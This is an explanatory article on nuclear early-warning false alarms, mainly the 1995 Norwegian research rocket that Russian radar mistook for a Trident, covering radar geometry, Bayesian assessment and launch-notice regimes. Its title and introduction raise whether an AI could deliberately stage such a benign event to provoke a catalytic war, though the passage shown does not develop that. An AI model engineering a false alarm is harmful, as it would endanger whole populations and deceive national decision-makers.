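# Harmless events misread as nuclear attack, and whether an AI could arrange one

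## How early warning works and which errors count here

An early warning system is the set of satellites, radars, command centres and crews that a state uses to detect a possible attack and alert its leaders while they can still respond. The United States and Russia run the two full-scale systems for ballistic missiles, and both have a record of false alarms, or warnings of attack when there was none. Some came from broken equipment. Others began with a benign event, meaning a real but harmless one such as a research launch, which someone along the chain mistook for the start of an attack. Researchers study such errors because they fear inadvertent nuclear war, in which a state fires because its leaders wrongly believe that an attack has begun or is about to.

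The error has taken several forms. During the Suez crisis of 1956, separate reports together seemed to indicate a Soviet offensive. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. In 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket from Norway. An actor who understood the error might try to cause it on purpose. Strategists use the term catalytic war for a war between two states that a third actor deliberately provokes. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler include terrorist groups among those who might stage something that resembles an attack by the other side. A newer question is whether an AI could stage such an event.

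### From detection to decision

Detection usually starts with the heat of a missile's exhaust, which consists mainly of water vapour and carbon dioxide. When hot, both glow strongly at particular infrared wavelengths. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how Russian designers used this. Cold air absorbs sunlight at the same wavelengths, so the earth looks fairly dark behind the plume. The satellites also view American missile fields at a grazing angle, so most of the powered flight appears against black space. However, the air also hides the missile until it has climbed between 10 and 40 kilometres, depending on the wavelength, which delays detection. On the timeline of Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an American satellite detects the plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch, and the motor burns for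 four to seven minutes. Ground radars then track the object itself, and computers project where it came from and where it will land. Neither the satellites nor the radars can show what the rocket carries.

Classification comes next. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, that divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's location and heading to work out whether it threatens American interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Crews can trade sensitivity against the rate of false reports, but the command accepts that no setting will eliminate them.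 It has a launch category for sounding rockets, which carry research instruments up and fall back without entering orbit, though it considers detection of them by its sensors unlikely but possible.

The next stage is attack assessment, the judgement of whether an attack is under way, how large it is and where it is going. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the American senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this stage as a series of three conferences, each involving more senior people. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, finds a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they take first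 steps to help their forces survive. The third, a missile attack conference, adds the president.

Very few detections reach the higher levels of conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American crews held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went up to a threat assessment conference. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

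The Soviet and Russian chain is harder to describe, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The system grades an alarm, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Lower command centres may have to confirm the alarm before it reaches the General Staff, though some alarms probably go up automatically. A duty officer at the General Staff then sets up a conference call, which analysts believe must include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase", a terminal that links him to the nuclear command system. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. It connects the channels so that they can carry a launch order, which they cannot do in peacetime, but it does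 not itself launch any weapons.

The two chains also differ in who must approve a launch. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar writing for NTI, an American non-profit, stresses that a US president does not need anyone else's approval. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that Russian permission to fire requires a code from at least two of the three briefcases.

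### The minutes available and launch on warning

A missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). To fire before the warheads land, the United States has to detect the attack, assess it, brief the president, get a decision and transmit the order within that time. The Congressional Research Service still estimated in 2024 that this leaves the president less than ten minutes. Lewis's timeline leaves two or three at best, because he counts the time officers need to confirm that the alarm is real. Executing the order also takes time, which Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put at two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

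Russian leaders have had even less time. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that an American Trident missile launched from a submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. One launched from the Pacific could arrive without warning, because neither radars nor satellites covered that approach. Russia has since modernised its radars and satellites, but the missile's flight time still limits how much warning they can give.

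The minutes matter so much because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. Its defenders argue that an attacker who expects to find empty silos gains little by striking first. Critics object that a leader would be acting on data that may be wrong, and Lewis adds that no one can recall the order. The alternative is to wait for explosions and retaliate with whatever survives. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, defenders of the current American posture reply that US forces can withstand a first attack and that a president does not have to launch on warning.

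Analysts use similar terms for different launch postures. Barrett and colleagues reserve "launch on warning" for a decision based on one family of sensors, satellite or radar, and use "launch under attack" when both must agree. Podvig uses "launch from under attack" for a retaliation ordered after the first detonations, while more warheads are still arriving. Under the definition above, both of the postures Barrett and colleagues describe are launch on warning, but Podvig's "launch from under attack" is not.

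Analysts also disagree about what Moscow would do. Podvig writes that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, and that after the preliminary command the General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, gives launch on warning a larger role, listing it beside the counterstrike as a main option of Soviet doctrine. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has named "reliable data" on a missile launch as grounds for nuclear use. Podvig suspects that this wording may serve to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has not changed. He may well be right, but he is making an inference about a secret procedure, and much of the argument over how dangerous a Russian false alarm is depends on that inference.

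### Four causes of false alarm

The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 each had a different cause. In June 1980 an equipment fault, a bad chip, filled warning messages with missiles that did not exist. In November 1979 an exercise error put simulated attack data into the live computers. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and a White House document published by the National Security Archive records that the projected impact area of one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a spent rocket body, close to falling out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False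 Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

Those four don't include natural phenomena, though much of the daily sorting involves them. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a missile's plume, and a Soviet commission reportedly traced the alarm of September 1983 to software that mishandled a signal in difficult lighting.

Benign events differ from other false alarms in where the mistake occurs. When the chip failed, no sensor had detected anything. When sunlight sets off an alarm, the detector has registered real light, but there is no rocket. With a research launch or a falling rocket body, the sensor has detected a real object at roughly the reported height and speed, but people, or the programs they wrote, misinterpret it. So a crew that checks a second sensor may well get confirmation.

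The causes overlap. The Kuril launches were a military exercise, but the missiles were real and the sensors detected them correctly, so in this respect the launches are closer to the Norwegian rocket than to the simulated data of 1979.

The three main episodes also do not all fit equally well the description of a harmless event caused by a third party, meaning an actor other than the two states that might fight. The 1995 rocket fits best, but NASA launched it with Norwegian scientists, and NASA is an agency of the country whose missiles Russia feared. The 1956 reports fit only in part, because they concerned American allies, Syria and birds, but also the Soviet fleet, which belonged to the adversary. There was also no missile warning network in 1956. Ryabikhin dates the first Soviet intercontinental missile unit to 1958 and the start of work at the first Soviet missile warning complex to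 August 1970. For 1956, "early warning" therefore has to mean air defence and intelligence reporting. The U-2 of 1962 belonged to one of the two adversaries and involved no third party. It is included because it was a real aircraft, off course, whose presence the other side could read as something worse.

### The same track in calm and in crisis

How much should a crew or a leader believe a warning? Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

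posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely an attack seemed, relative to no attack, before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is not. The posterior odds are the odds a consistent reasoner should give an attack after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a certain radar track would appear with probability 0.8 if an attack were starting and 0.004 if none were (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.004 = 200. In a calm week, the prior odds of attack might be 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 1 to 5,000, a probability of about 0.02 per cent, and the sensible reaction is to look for another explanation. In a severe crisis, the prior odds might be 1 to 500, and the same track would raise them to 2 to 5, a probability of about 29 per cent. The radar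 is equally reliable in both cases, and the results differ because the officers thought an attack was more likely during the crisis before they saw the track.

These probabilities are harder to estimate in real cases. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats them as degrees of belief and warns that they may be fuzzy because the evidence for estimating them is thin. Nobody has a frequency of surprise nuclear attacks to work from. The likelihood ratio can also change. A crisis brings more patrols, exercises and stray aircraft, which makes innocent tracks more common and should lower the ratio. An officer who raises the prior during a crisis without also lowering the ratio for this reason will overestimate the chance of an attack.

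The rule also quantifies the problem that benign events pose. A second sensor helps greatly if the first detected a glint of sunlight, because a radar will rarely report a missile in the same place by coincidence. But if the first track came from a research rocket, the radar and the satellite can both detect it, much as they would detect a weapon. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then close to 1, so the odds hardly change. Evidence about who launched the rocket, and why, would change them far more.

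Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that both countries require warnings from two types of sensor when relations are calm, but only one during a crisis, to save time. They acknowledge that analysts disagree about what the two countries actually do. If the assumption is right, officers would require less corroboration in a crisis, when they are also most inclined to believe that an attack is under way.

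## How a Norwegian research rocket came to look like a missile

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage sounding rocket, from the Andøya range on an island off northern Norway. They wanted to know what drives a fountain of charged particles that rises from the upper atmosphere on the Earth's day side to thousands of kilometres into space. A satellite had discovered the fountain about ten years earlier, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, and the scientists now needed a rocket that could climb into it. *SCIFER* (Arnoldy, Lynch and colleagues, 1996) reports that the rocket crossed the fountain at about 1,400 km, between the heights that earlier satellites had sampled.

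Nobody could announce the exact minute of launch beforehand, because the countdown had a hold at two and a half minutes to wait for the right conditions. Observers on Svalbard, the archipelago north of Norway, watched the aurora and incoming solar wind data. Deehr's *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations* gives the launch time as 06:24:48 Universal Time. The rocket flew almost due north over Svalbard and came down on the polar ice cap. Figures for its highest point, or apogee, range from 1,400 km in Postol's *How a nuclear near-miss in ’95 would be a disaster today* (2015) to nearly 1,500 km from NASA. The most widely repeated figure is 1,453 km, and the calculations below use 1,450.

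The countdown plan in Deehr allowed about 12 minutes from launch to apogee. Free fall from 1,450 km takes about another 11 minutes, so the total roughly fits the usual figure of 24 minutes. NASA's *Arctic CAPER still standing by for launch* (1999) predicted that a later rocket of the same type, launched from the same range, would fly for 25 minutes and reach an apogee of about 1,400 km.

Launches from Andøya were routine, since the range had already fired more than 600 rockets. *Sub-orbital and science services*, a page by the range's operator, Andøya Space, mentions vehicles from small meteorological rockets up to the Black Brant XII. But according to Podvig, this rocket was significantly larger than any launched from the site before. Its four motors alone measure almost 15 metres end to end, based on the lengths in a NASA data sheet, *Black Brant XII Launch Vehicle*. The same campaign included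 two meteorological rockets, which the planners expected to fall into the sea about 100 km away, while the Black Brant's last stage was to come down about 1,800 km away.

### What the radar at Olenegorsk could see

The radar that detected the rocket stands near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula in north-western Russia, about 730 km from Andøya. It is a Dnepr, a first-generation Soviet early warning radar with a wavelength of nearly two metres. Its beam is half a degree wide at its narrowest, or more than 6 km across at that distance. The radar therefore registers an object as a point with a position and a speed, so the crew cannot see its shape.

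The curve of the Earth also hides anything low over Andøya. Imagine a straight line that leaves the radar horizontally. The ground curves away beneath it, so the line gets higher above the surface the further it goes. After a distance d, Pythagoras's theorem gives (R + h)² = R² + d², where R is the Earth's radius and h is the height of the line above the ground. Since h is small compared with R, this simplifies to

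h ≈ d² / 2R = 730² / (2 × 6,371) ≈ 42 km

The air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and the usual correction for this lowers the figure to about 31 km. But the rocket had to climb much higher, because the lowest part of the radar's coverage points about 5.5 degrees above the horizontal. That adds roughly 730 km × tan 5.5°, or 70 km, to the uncorrected 42 km. A rocket straight above Andøya would therefore come into view at about 110 km.

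A rocket that stayed below 110 km would not have appeared on Olenegorsk's screens, which may be one reason why 600 earlier launches had prepared the Russian crews so poorly.

It also determined which parts of the Black Brant the crew could detect. Forden and colleagues found that the first two stages dropped off too low for the radar to see. The third motor also burned out below the radar's view, but its empty casing was moving fast enough to coast up into view. By then the fourth stage was ahead of the casing and climbing.

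### Why speed comes before the impact point

The apogee gives a fair estimate of how fast the rocket was moving when its last motor stopped. If all of its energy of motion went into gaining height, and gravity weakened with distance from the Earth as it should, then

v = √(2gH × R / (R + H)) ≈ 4.8 km/s

where g is 9.81 m/s² and H is 1,450 km. Strictly, this is the speed that would carry an object straight up from the ground to that height. The real rocket began coasting from well above the ground, which lowers the figure. It was also moving sideways, which raises it again. The two corrections nearly cancel, and the result is about 4.7 km/s.

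The fourth motor supplied about half of that speed in 18 seconds. The burning time follows from the thrust and total impulse in *Black Brant XII Launch Vehicle*. According to the sheet, the rocket can reach 1,500 km with a payload of 300 pounds (136 kg). With that payload, the standard rocket equation gives a speed gain of about 2.3 km/s from the fourth motor.

That late burst of speed explains why the first seconds of a radar track can mislead. A few readings can show that an object is moving fast and climbing, but calculating where it will land requires assuming that the motor has finished firing. Just before the fourth motor fired, a correct projection on that assumption would have put the impact about 460 km north of Andøya, because the spent third stage was expected to fall there, according to Norway's advance notice. After 18 more seconds of thrust, the projected distance was about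 1,820 km.

Measurement errors also make the impact point uncertain, even after the thrust ends. The Dnepr's published elevation error is about 50 arcminutes, or nearly a degree, which amounts to 11 km of height at this distance. With that error, two readings 30 seconds apart would leave the rate of climb uncertain by about 0.5 km/s, enough to move the impact point by roughly 200 km. A real tracking program does better by combining many readings, but it still needs a longer track to predict the impact than to recognise a fast, climbing object.

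### The resemblance to a Trident

A fast object climbing from the sea off Norway could be a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. Andøya is an island, and when radar first picks up a rocket at about 110 km, the launch point has to be calculated backwards through the powered flight. It would have been hard to distinguish a launcher on the shore from a submarine a little way out.

The rocket resembled a missile in much more than its launch point. Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's trajectory with those of the two Trident models then in service and found a Trident counterpart for each part of the rocket that the radar could detect. The sizes below come from *Black Brant XII Launch Vehicle*.

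| Part of the Black Brant XII | Length and diameter | What the radar could detect | What it resembled on a Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First motor (Talos) | 3.4 m × 0.79 m | Nothing | – |
| Second motor (Taurus) | 4.2 m × 0.58 m | Nothing | – |
| Third motor (Black Brant) | 5.3 m × 0.44 m | Empty casing, trailing behind | Discarded first stage |
| Fourth motor (Nihka), with payload above | 1.9 m × 0.44 m (motor only) | Main object, climbing | Second stage under power |
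| Nosecone | – | Separation from the main object | Nosecone separation at a similar height and speed |

The rocket's pieces were far smaller than those of a Trident II, which is over two metres across. The radar could not reliably distinguish them by size, because the strength of an echo at a two-metre wavelength is a poor guide to the size of such small objects. The crew had to rely on height, speed and the spacing between the pieces, all of which matched a Trident's.

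It is less certain how much of this the Russian computers picked up. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar's software would raise an alarm at such a pattern. They had NASA's track of the rocket and public information about the Trident, but no Russian radar records, and Russia had published no official details. Their comparison shows that the crew had good reason to think of a Trident, but it cannot show which feature triggered the alarm or whether the software used them all.

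Some retellings add details that do not fit this reconstruction. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the officers at Olenegorsk detected what appeared to be a four-stage missile. But if two of the stages never rose into view, the radar crew could hardly have counted four, and the number probably comes from what people later learned about the rocket. In other accounts, the separating stages looked like several warheads. The radar would have shown several objects, but they would have more closely resembled a single missile shedding its used parts.

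### One explosion to blind the radars

Forden and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect likeness to a Trident does not explain why one missile, flying away from Russia, would look like the start of a war.

They answer that the missile might not have been meant to hit anything on the ground. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from the air over a wide area. Those electrons absorb and bend radio waves, which disturbs long-wavelength radars such as the Dnepr more than short-wavelength ones. An attacker could therefore fire one missile ahead of the main force and explode its warheads high up, between the Russian radars and the missiles that followed. For a while, the radars would not be able to show how many warheads were coming. Postol, who also worked on the 2000 analysis, writes that the events of 1995 exactly fitted the template of such an attack.

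The two accounts differ over which missiles the explosion would have hidden. In the 2000 analysis, they could be Minutemen, the American land-based missiles, or Tridents from the North Atlantic. Postol stresses the Tridents, which submarines would have launched earlier and which would still have been below the radar horizon. The Minuteman version has a timing problem, because a Minuteman from North Dakota needs more than 20 minutes to reach northern Norway, and most of its flight would have been over before the explosion hid it. Russian satellites were also watching the silo fields and had reported no launch.

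The Trident version avoids that problem because the flight is much shorter and the satellites did not cover the Atlantic. But Postol also claims that in 1995 Russia had no working radar that could detect Tridents coming from the Atlantic. If so, the United States would have had little reason to blind the radars before a Trident attack from there. The earlier analysis is more consistent on this point, because in it Russian radars could cover the Atlantic approach until an explosion blinded them.

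No Russian record shows that anyone at Olenegorsk or in Moscow had a blinding attack in mind that morning. The scenario is an inference from the geometry and from what military planners on both sides knew about high-altitude explosions. Podvig, who also co-wrote the 2000 analysis, gives a simpler explanation of the 1995 alarm in his later account. He thinks the operators most likely never received Norway's notice, and that the rocket's unusual size may have added to the confusion. This is enough to account for an alarm at the radar, but the blinding scenario better explains why senior officers might have taken a single departing missile seriously.

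### The corridor from North Dakota

The rocket's path matters because a blinding explosion only helps an attacker if it happens in the right place. In the popular version of the story, the rocket flew along a corridor from the missile fields of North Dakota to Moscow. Forden and colleagues write that it flew directly across the path of a missile on that route. Postol writes that it coasted into the middle of the corridor between Grand Forks, a North Dakota missile base, and Moscow.

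On a globe, the shortest line from Grand Forks to Moscow passes over northern Scandinavia and crosses Andøya's longitude about 130 km south of the range. A missile would fly north of that line near Norway, because the Earth turns during its flight of nearly half an hour and it has to aim ahead of Moscow. By a rough calculation, it would cross Andøya's longitude about 110 km north of the range.

The Black Brant did cross the corridor, probably within about three minutes of launch, but the popular version is wrong about its direction. The rocket was heading north and soon left the corridor, while an American missile at that point would have been heading south-east towards Moscow. For the blinding scenario, only the crossing matters, because an explosion there would have been between Olenegorsk and any missiles arriving from North Dakota.

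The northward heading was also the easiest part of the track to establish. The Dnepr's error in bearing is about 10 arcminutes, or some 2 km at this distance, which is much smaller than its error in elevation. The rocket moved roughly 40 km north every half minute. Its last motor probably stopped less than two minutes after launch, and another minute of readings should have been enough to show that it would not land in Russia.

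The alert reportedly lasted longer than that. Forden and colleagues write that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its apogee, and suggest that the lack of information about Tridents may explain the delay. The blinding scenario is another possible reason. A missile meant to explode high over the Norwegian Sea does not have to be heading for Russia, so the rocket's direction alone could not rule out such an attack. Seeing the rocket leave the corridor without exploding would have been better evidence.

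The Olenegorsk radar may have lost the rocket before the ten minutes were up. Its published coverage ends about 34.5 degrees above the horizontal, and the rocket would have passed that limit less than four minutes after launch, at a height of roughly 640 km. At its highest point, the rocket was at about 41 degrees. If so, either a second radar picked it up, perhaps the longer-range one at Pechora, further east, or computers extended the existing track. In both cases the path led north over Svalbard to the polar ice, away from Russia.

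## How launch notices work and why Norway's failed

A launch notification tells other states in advance that someone will fire a rocket or missile, so that a radar crew has an innocent explanation for the track before it appears. Norway announced its launch in a diplomatic note to the heads of the foreign missions in Oslo, dated 21 December 1994, five weeks before the rocket appeared on the screens at Olenegorsk. Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, published the full text in 2005.

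### What the note contained

The Norwegian foreign ministry announced a scientific campaign of three rockets, one of them a Black Brant XII in "a four stage configuration". Depending on scientific conditions, they could launch between 05:00 and 12:00 local time on any of the 27 days from 15 January to 10 February. The Black Brant launched at about 07:25 on 25 January, the eleventh day of that period.

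Most of the note lists impact areas for shipping. The first stage would fall within 0.7 nautical miles (1.3 km) of the launcher. The fourth stage was predicted to land at 85°38′ north, in an ellipse that stretched up to 325 nautical miles (about 600 km) north and south of that point. Taken literally, the ellipse extended past the North Pole. Few ships sail there in January, so the fourth-stage prediction was of little use to sailors, but a radar crew could have learned more from it than from anything else in the note.

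The ministry gave no apogee, no trajectory and no exact launch time, which nobody knew yet. Nor did it mention that this rocket was larger than its predecessors. A careful reader could have worked out some of this from the last stage's impact point, about 1,800 km away. If a rocket covers that distance on the path that needs the least speed, its apogee is roughly

h = (R / 2) × (sin θ + cos θ − 1) ≈ 420 km

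where R is the Earth's radius and θ is half the angle between the launch and impact points, measured at the Earth's centre (here about 8.2 degrees). That is far above the 110 km or so at which a rocket over Andøya came into Olenegorsk's view. So the reader could have predicted that the radar would detect this one. But the real rocket flew a much steeper path and climbed more than three times as high, which nobody could have worked out from the note.

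The ministry asked the embassies to pass the information to their national authorities and said no reply was necessary. Norway therefore got no confirmation that the notice had reached any radar operators.

### Where the notice went

Russia received the notice. Its officials confirmed this soon after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995). The Oslo Nuclear Project, a University of Oslo group that has built a teaching simulation on Norwegian archives, also states that Norway had notified the Russian authorities. A Norwegian Defence Ministry spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the notice went out on 14 December, but in The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, a diplomat at Norway's Moscow embassy said the note was dated 21 December. The spokesman may have been mistaken, or Norway may have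 sent an earlier message through another channel. On either date, Russia had at least five weeks' notice before the launch.

The usual explanation is that Norway's note got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999) adds that the note apparently never reached the missile force's command centre. Russian journalists give much the same explanation in extracts quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). One wrote in 2014 in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Defence Ministry's newspaper, that Norway had warned Russia on time but "something didn't work". A military newspaper had no obvious reason to invent a Russian failure. But none of these writers identifies the office where the note stopped.

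An unnamed Russian general told the press that Foreign Ministry officials had taken the note too literally and informed sailors but not the military. The note's wording partly supports him, since the list of impact areas follows a sentence about "seagoing traffic". However, the request to inform national authorities was not limited to sea traffic, and as a military officer he may have preferred to blame the diplomats.

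The diplomats blamed the military. Yury Fokin, who headed the Foreign Ministry department responsible, said that his ministry had relayed the notice to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. If he was right, the general's story is wrong, and the notice was lost inside the military after arriving almost four weeks before the launch. Fokin was also defending his own side, and he had just become ambassador to Oslo, which gave him a reason to clear the Norwegians of blame. But he gave exact dates that the Defence Ministry could have disputed, and it declined to comment. His statement is the best evidence of where the notice went, though it is one official's word. The second date was the day before Russian troops stormed Grozny, the Chechen capital. The Defence Ministry may have overlooked a notice about a research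 rocket that week, but this is a guess.

Another possibility is that the notice arrived but struck nobody as unusual. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggests that the operators may have expected just another launch from Andøya and not noticed that this rocket was much bigger. The evidence for this is circumstantial, based on what the note left out and how a busy reader would probably have understood it.

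In 2005 Podvig thought it possible either that the note had been lost or that nobody had noticed the rocket's size. By 2025 he leaned towards the note having been lost, and it may not have reached the early-warning command centre either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the message failed to reach the warning crew "for unknown reasons". That seems right about the last step. Fokin's account makes a failure inside the Defence Ministry more likely than one at the Foreign Ministry, but only the radar unit's own records could show whether the crew had the note.

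### What a delivered notice would have changed

The invented example in the first section gives a rough idea of how much Norway's note would have weakened the evidence of an attack. In that example, a suspicious track had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.004 = 200. A crew with the note would have known that a large research rocket was due on one of 27 mornings, so the probability of an innocent track on any one of them would have been at least 1/27, or about 0.037. That lowers the ratio to 0.8 ÷ 0.037, or about 22.

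A call on the morning of the launch would have helped far more. If the crew knows that a research rocket is about to go up, they will almost certainly see a track even without an attack. The ratio then falls to about 0.8, so the track is no evidence of attack. This assumes that the crew trusts the notice, but a state planning an attack could announce a research launch as cover.

Norway changed its procedures after the incident, according to Podvig. In January 1999 the chief spokesman for Russia's missile forces announced that their sensors had detected another Norwegian research launch and confirmed that it posed no threat, the Jamestown Foundation reported at the time. The rocket was probably CAPER, the Black Brant XII that NASA was waiting to launch from Andøya. If so, Russian crews tracked the same type of rocket from the same range as four years earlier, but this time treated it as routine.

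The Jamestown Foundation concluded that the two Russian ministries were communicating better and that the warning computers had apparently improved. Better communication would be enough to explain the result, because a crew expecting a research rocket can dismiss the track even if the computer still classifies it as a missile. The crews of 1999 also remembered the 1995 incident, so it is hard to credit the notice alone.

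### What states have agreed to announce

No agreement between Washington and Moscow required anyone to tell Russia about the Black Brant. Their main agreement on launch notices, signed in May 1988, covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Each side must announce such a launch at least 24 hours ahead. The two countries exchange these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices with a direct link. Russia's center is part of the Defence Ministry, so an American notice, unlike Norway's note, does not have to pass through the Foreign Ministry first.

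The agreement leaves out research rockets, satellite launchers, shorter-range missiles and every launch by a third country. The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, fills some of these gaps. More than 140 states have subscribed, including Russia, the United States and Norway, but not China. They agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and of rockets that carry satellites into space. The code is not legally binding, and Russia suspended its notices for a time from 2008. The code also does not mention research rockets, although some governments announce theirs voluntarily. The terms of both arrangements would therefore not cover another Black Brant launch.

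| | Norway's note, 1994 | US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of launch | Any of 27 mornings | Planned date, valid for four days | Launch window |
| Place of launch | Exact coordinates | Launch area, or for submarines a sea or a quarter of an ocean | Launch area |
| Kind of rocket | Name and number of stages | Intercontinental or submarine-launched missile | General class |
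| Direction | Only through the impact points | Only through the impact area | Planned direction |
| Impact area | Every stage | Warheads | Not required |

Norway's note compares well with the other two on everything except time. None of the three requires the apogee, which would have helped the crew at Olenegorsk recognise such a steep flight.

An older agreement, signed in 1971, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. It would have given Moscow grounds to contact Washington about the radar track in 1995. But the rocket was in the air for only 24 minutes, and an officer who suspected an American attack might not have believed an American denial.

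The most ambitious plan was a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up. American and Russian officers were to work there side by side around the clock and share what their satellites and radars detected. The two countries had already tried this on a small scale around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case computers mishandled the change of date and produced false warnings. Disputes over taxes and legal liability stalled the Moscow centre. Later governments tried to revive it, but it never opened.

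### Notices after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Under it, the two sides exchanged thousands of notices about the location and status of their missiles and bombers, but that exchange broke down in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. The duty to announce missile launches survived because it comes from the separate 1988 agreement, which has no expiry date. In 2023, Russia's Foreign Ministry promised to keep sending launch notices. The 1971 agreement and the Hague Code do not depend on New START either.

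Governments do not normally publish the notices, so it is harder to establish how well the arrangements work in practice. One case became public in November 2024, when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief advance notice through the risk reduction centres. Russia arguably did not have to send one, because the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range and submarine-launched missiles. The link therefore still worked when relations were very poor, and Russia used it for a real attack on a third country.

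Norway now needs such arrangements for much larger rockets. The German company Isar Aerospace launches its Spectrum rocket from a new spaceport on Andøya. Spectrum is 28 metres tall and two metres wide, roughly as wide as a Trident II and twice as long. On its first flight, in March 2025, it fell into the sea after about half a minute and never rose high enough for the Olenegorsk radar to detect it. In September 2026 a Spectrum reached orbit.

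The direction of these launches should help. Many satellites from Andøya will go into sun-synchronous orbits, which pass over each place at the same local time every day and are tilted about 98 degrees to the equator. Reaching that tilt from Andøya's latitude means flying roughly 23 degrees west of north, towards Greenland and away from Russia.

The Hague Code also covers Spectrum, because it is a satellite launcher. Norway's formal route is to send the notice to Austria, which runs the code's contact point in Vienna and distributes it to the other subscribers, including Russia. Warnings to ships and aircraft go out separately. The code's notices are confidential to its members, so outsiders cannot check what Norway wrote about Spectrum or whether it also contacted Moscow directly. The code leaves each government to pass the notice from its own officials to its radar crews, the step at which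 Norway's note most likely failed.

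## How far the 1995 alarm travelled

The Olenegorsk radar detected the Norwegian rocket, and by all indications the early warning system raised an alarm. Analysts and officials disagree about how many levels of command the alarm passed through, and whether it reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, while the rocket was still in the air. They also disagree about whether Russia came close to firing. Several people who believe that the briefcase sounded an alert also think that no launch was near, though many retellings treat the alert as proof that one was.

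### What happens when a Cheget is activated

Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the briefcase, has described the chain. David Hoffman reported his account in the Washington Post on 15 March 1998, and a senator reprinted the article two days later in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998). A general on duty receives the radar operators' warning on a terminal called Krokus. He passes it into Kavkaz, a network of cables, radio links and satellites, which sets off an alert on all three briefcases. Their holders can then talk to one another and watch the object's track. In this version, people decide whether to pass the warning on, and only the briefcase alert is automatic.

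Nikolai Sokov, who worked in the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry until 1992, described a more automatic system in an October 1997 policy memo, PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* In the extract that Russia Matters quotes, computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and the system then activated itself all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase. The alert level went back to normal within minutes.

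The briefcase holders can only give permission to launch, and neither version has anyone firing a missile from a briefcase. The General Staff controls the launch itself, although Hoffman adds that it may act on its own in some circumstances. In *Alexander Pikayev*, an interview for the American television series Frontline, the Russian arms control specialist called the briefcase a communication terminal with no red button.

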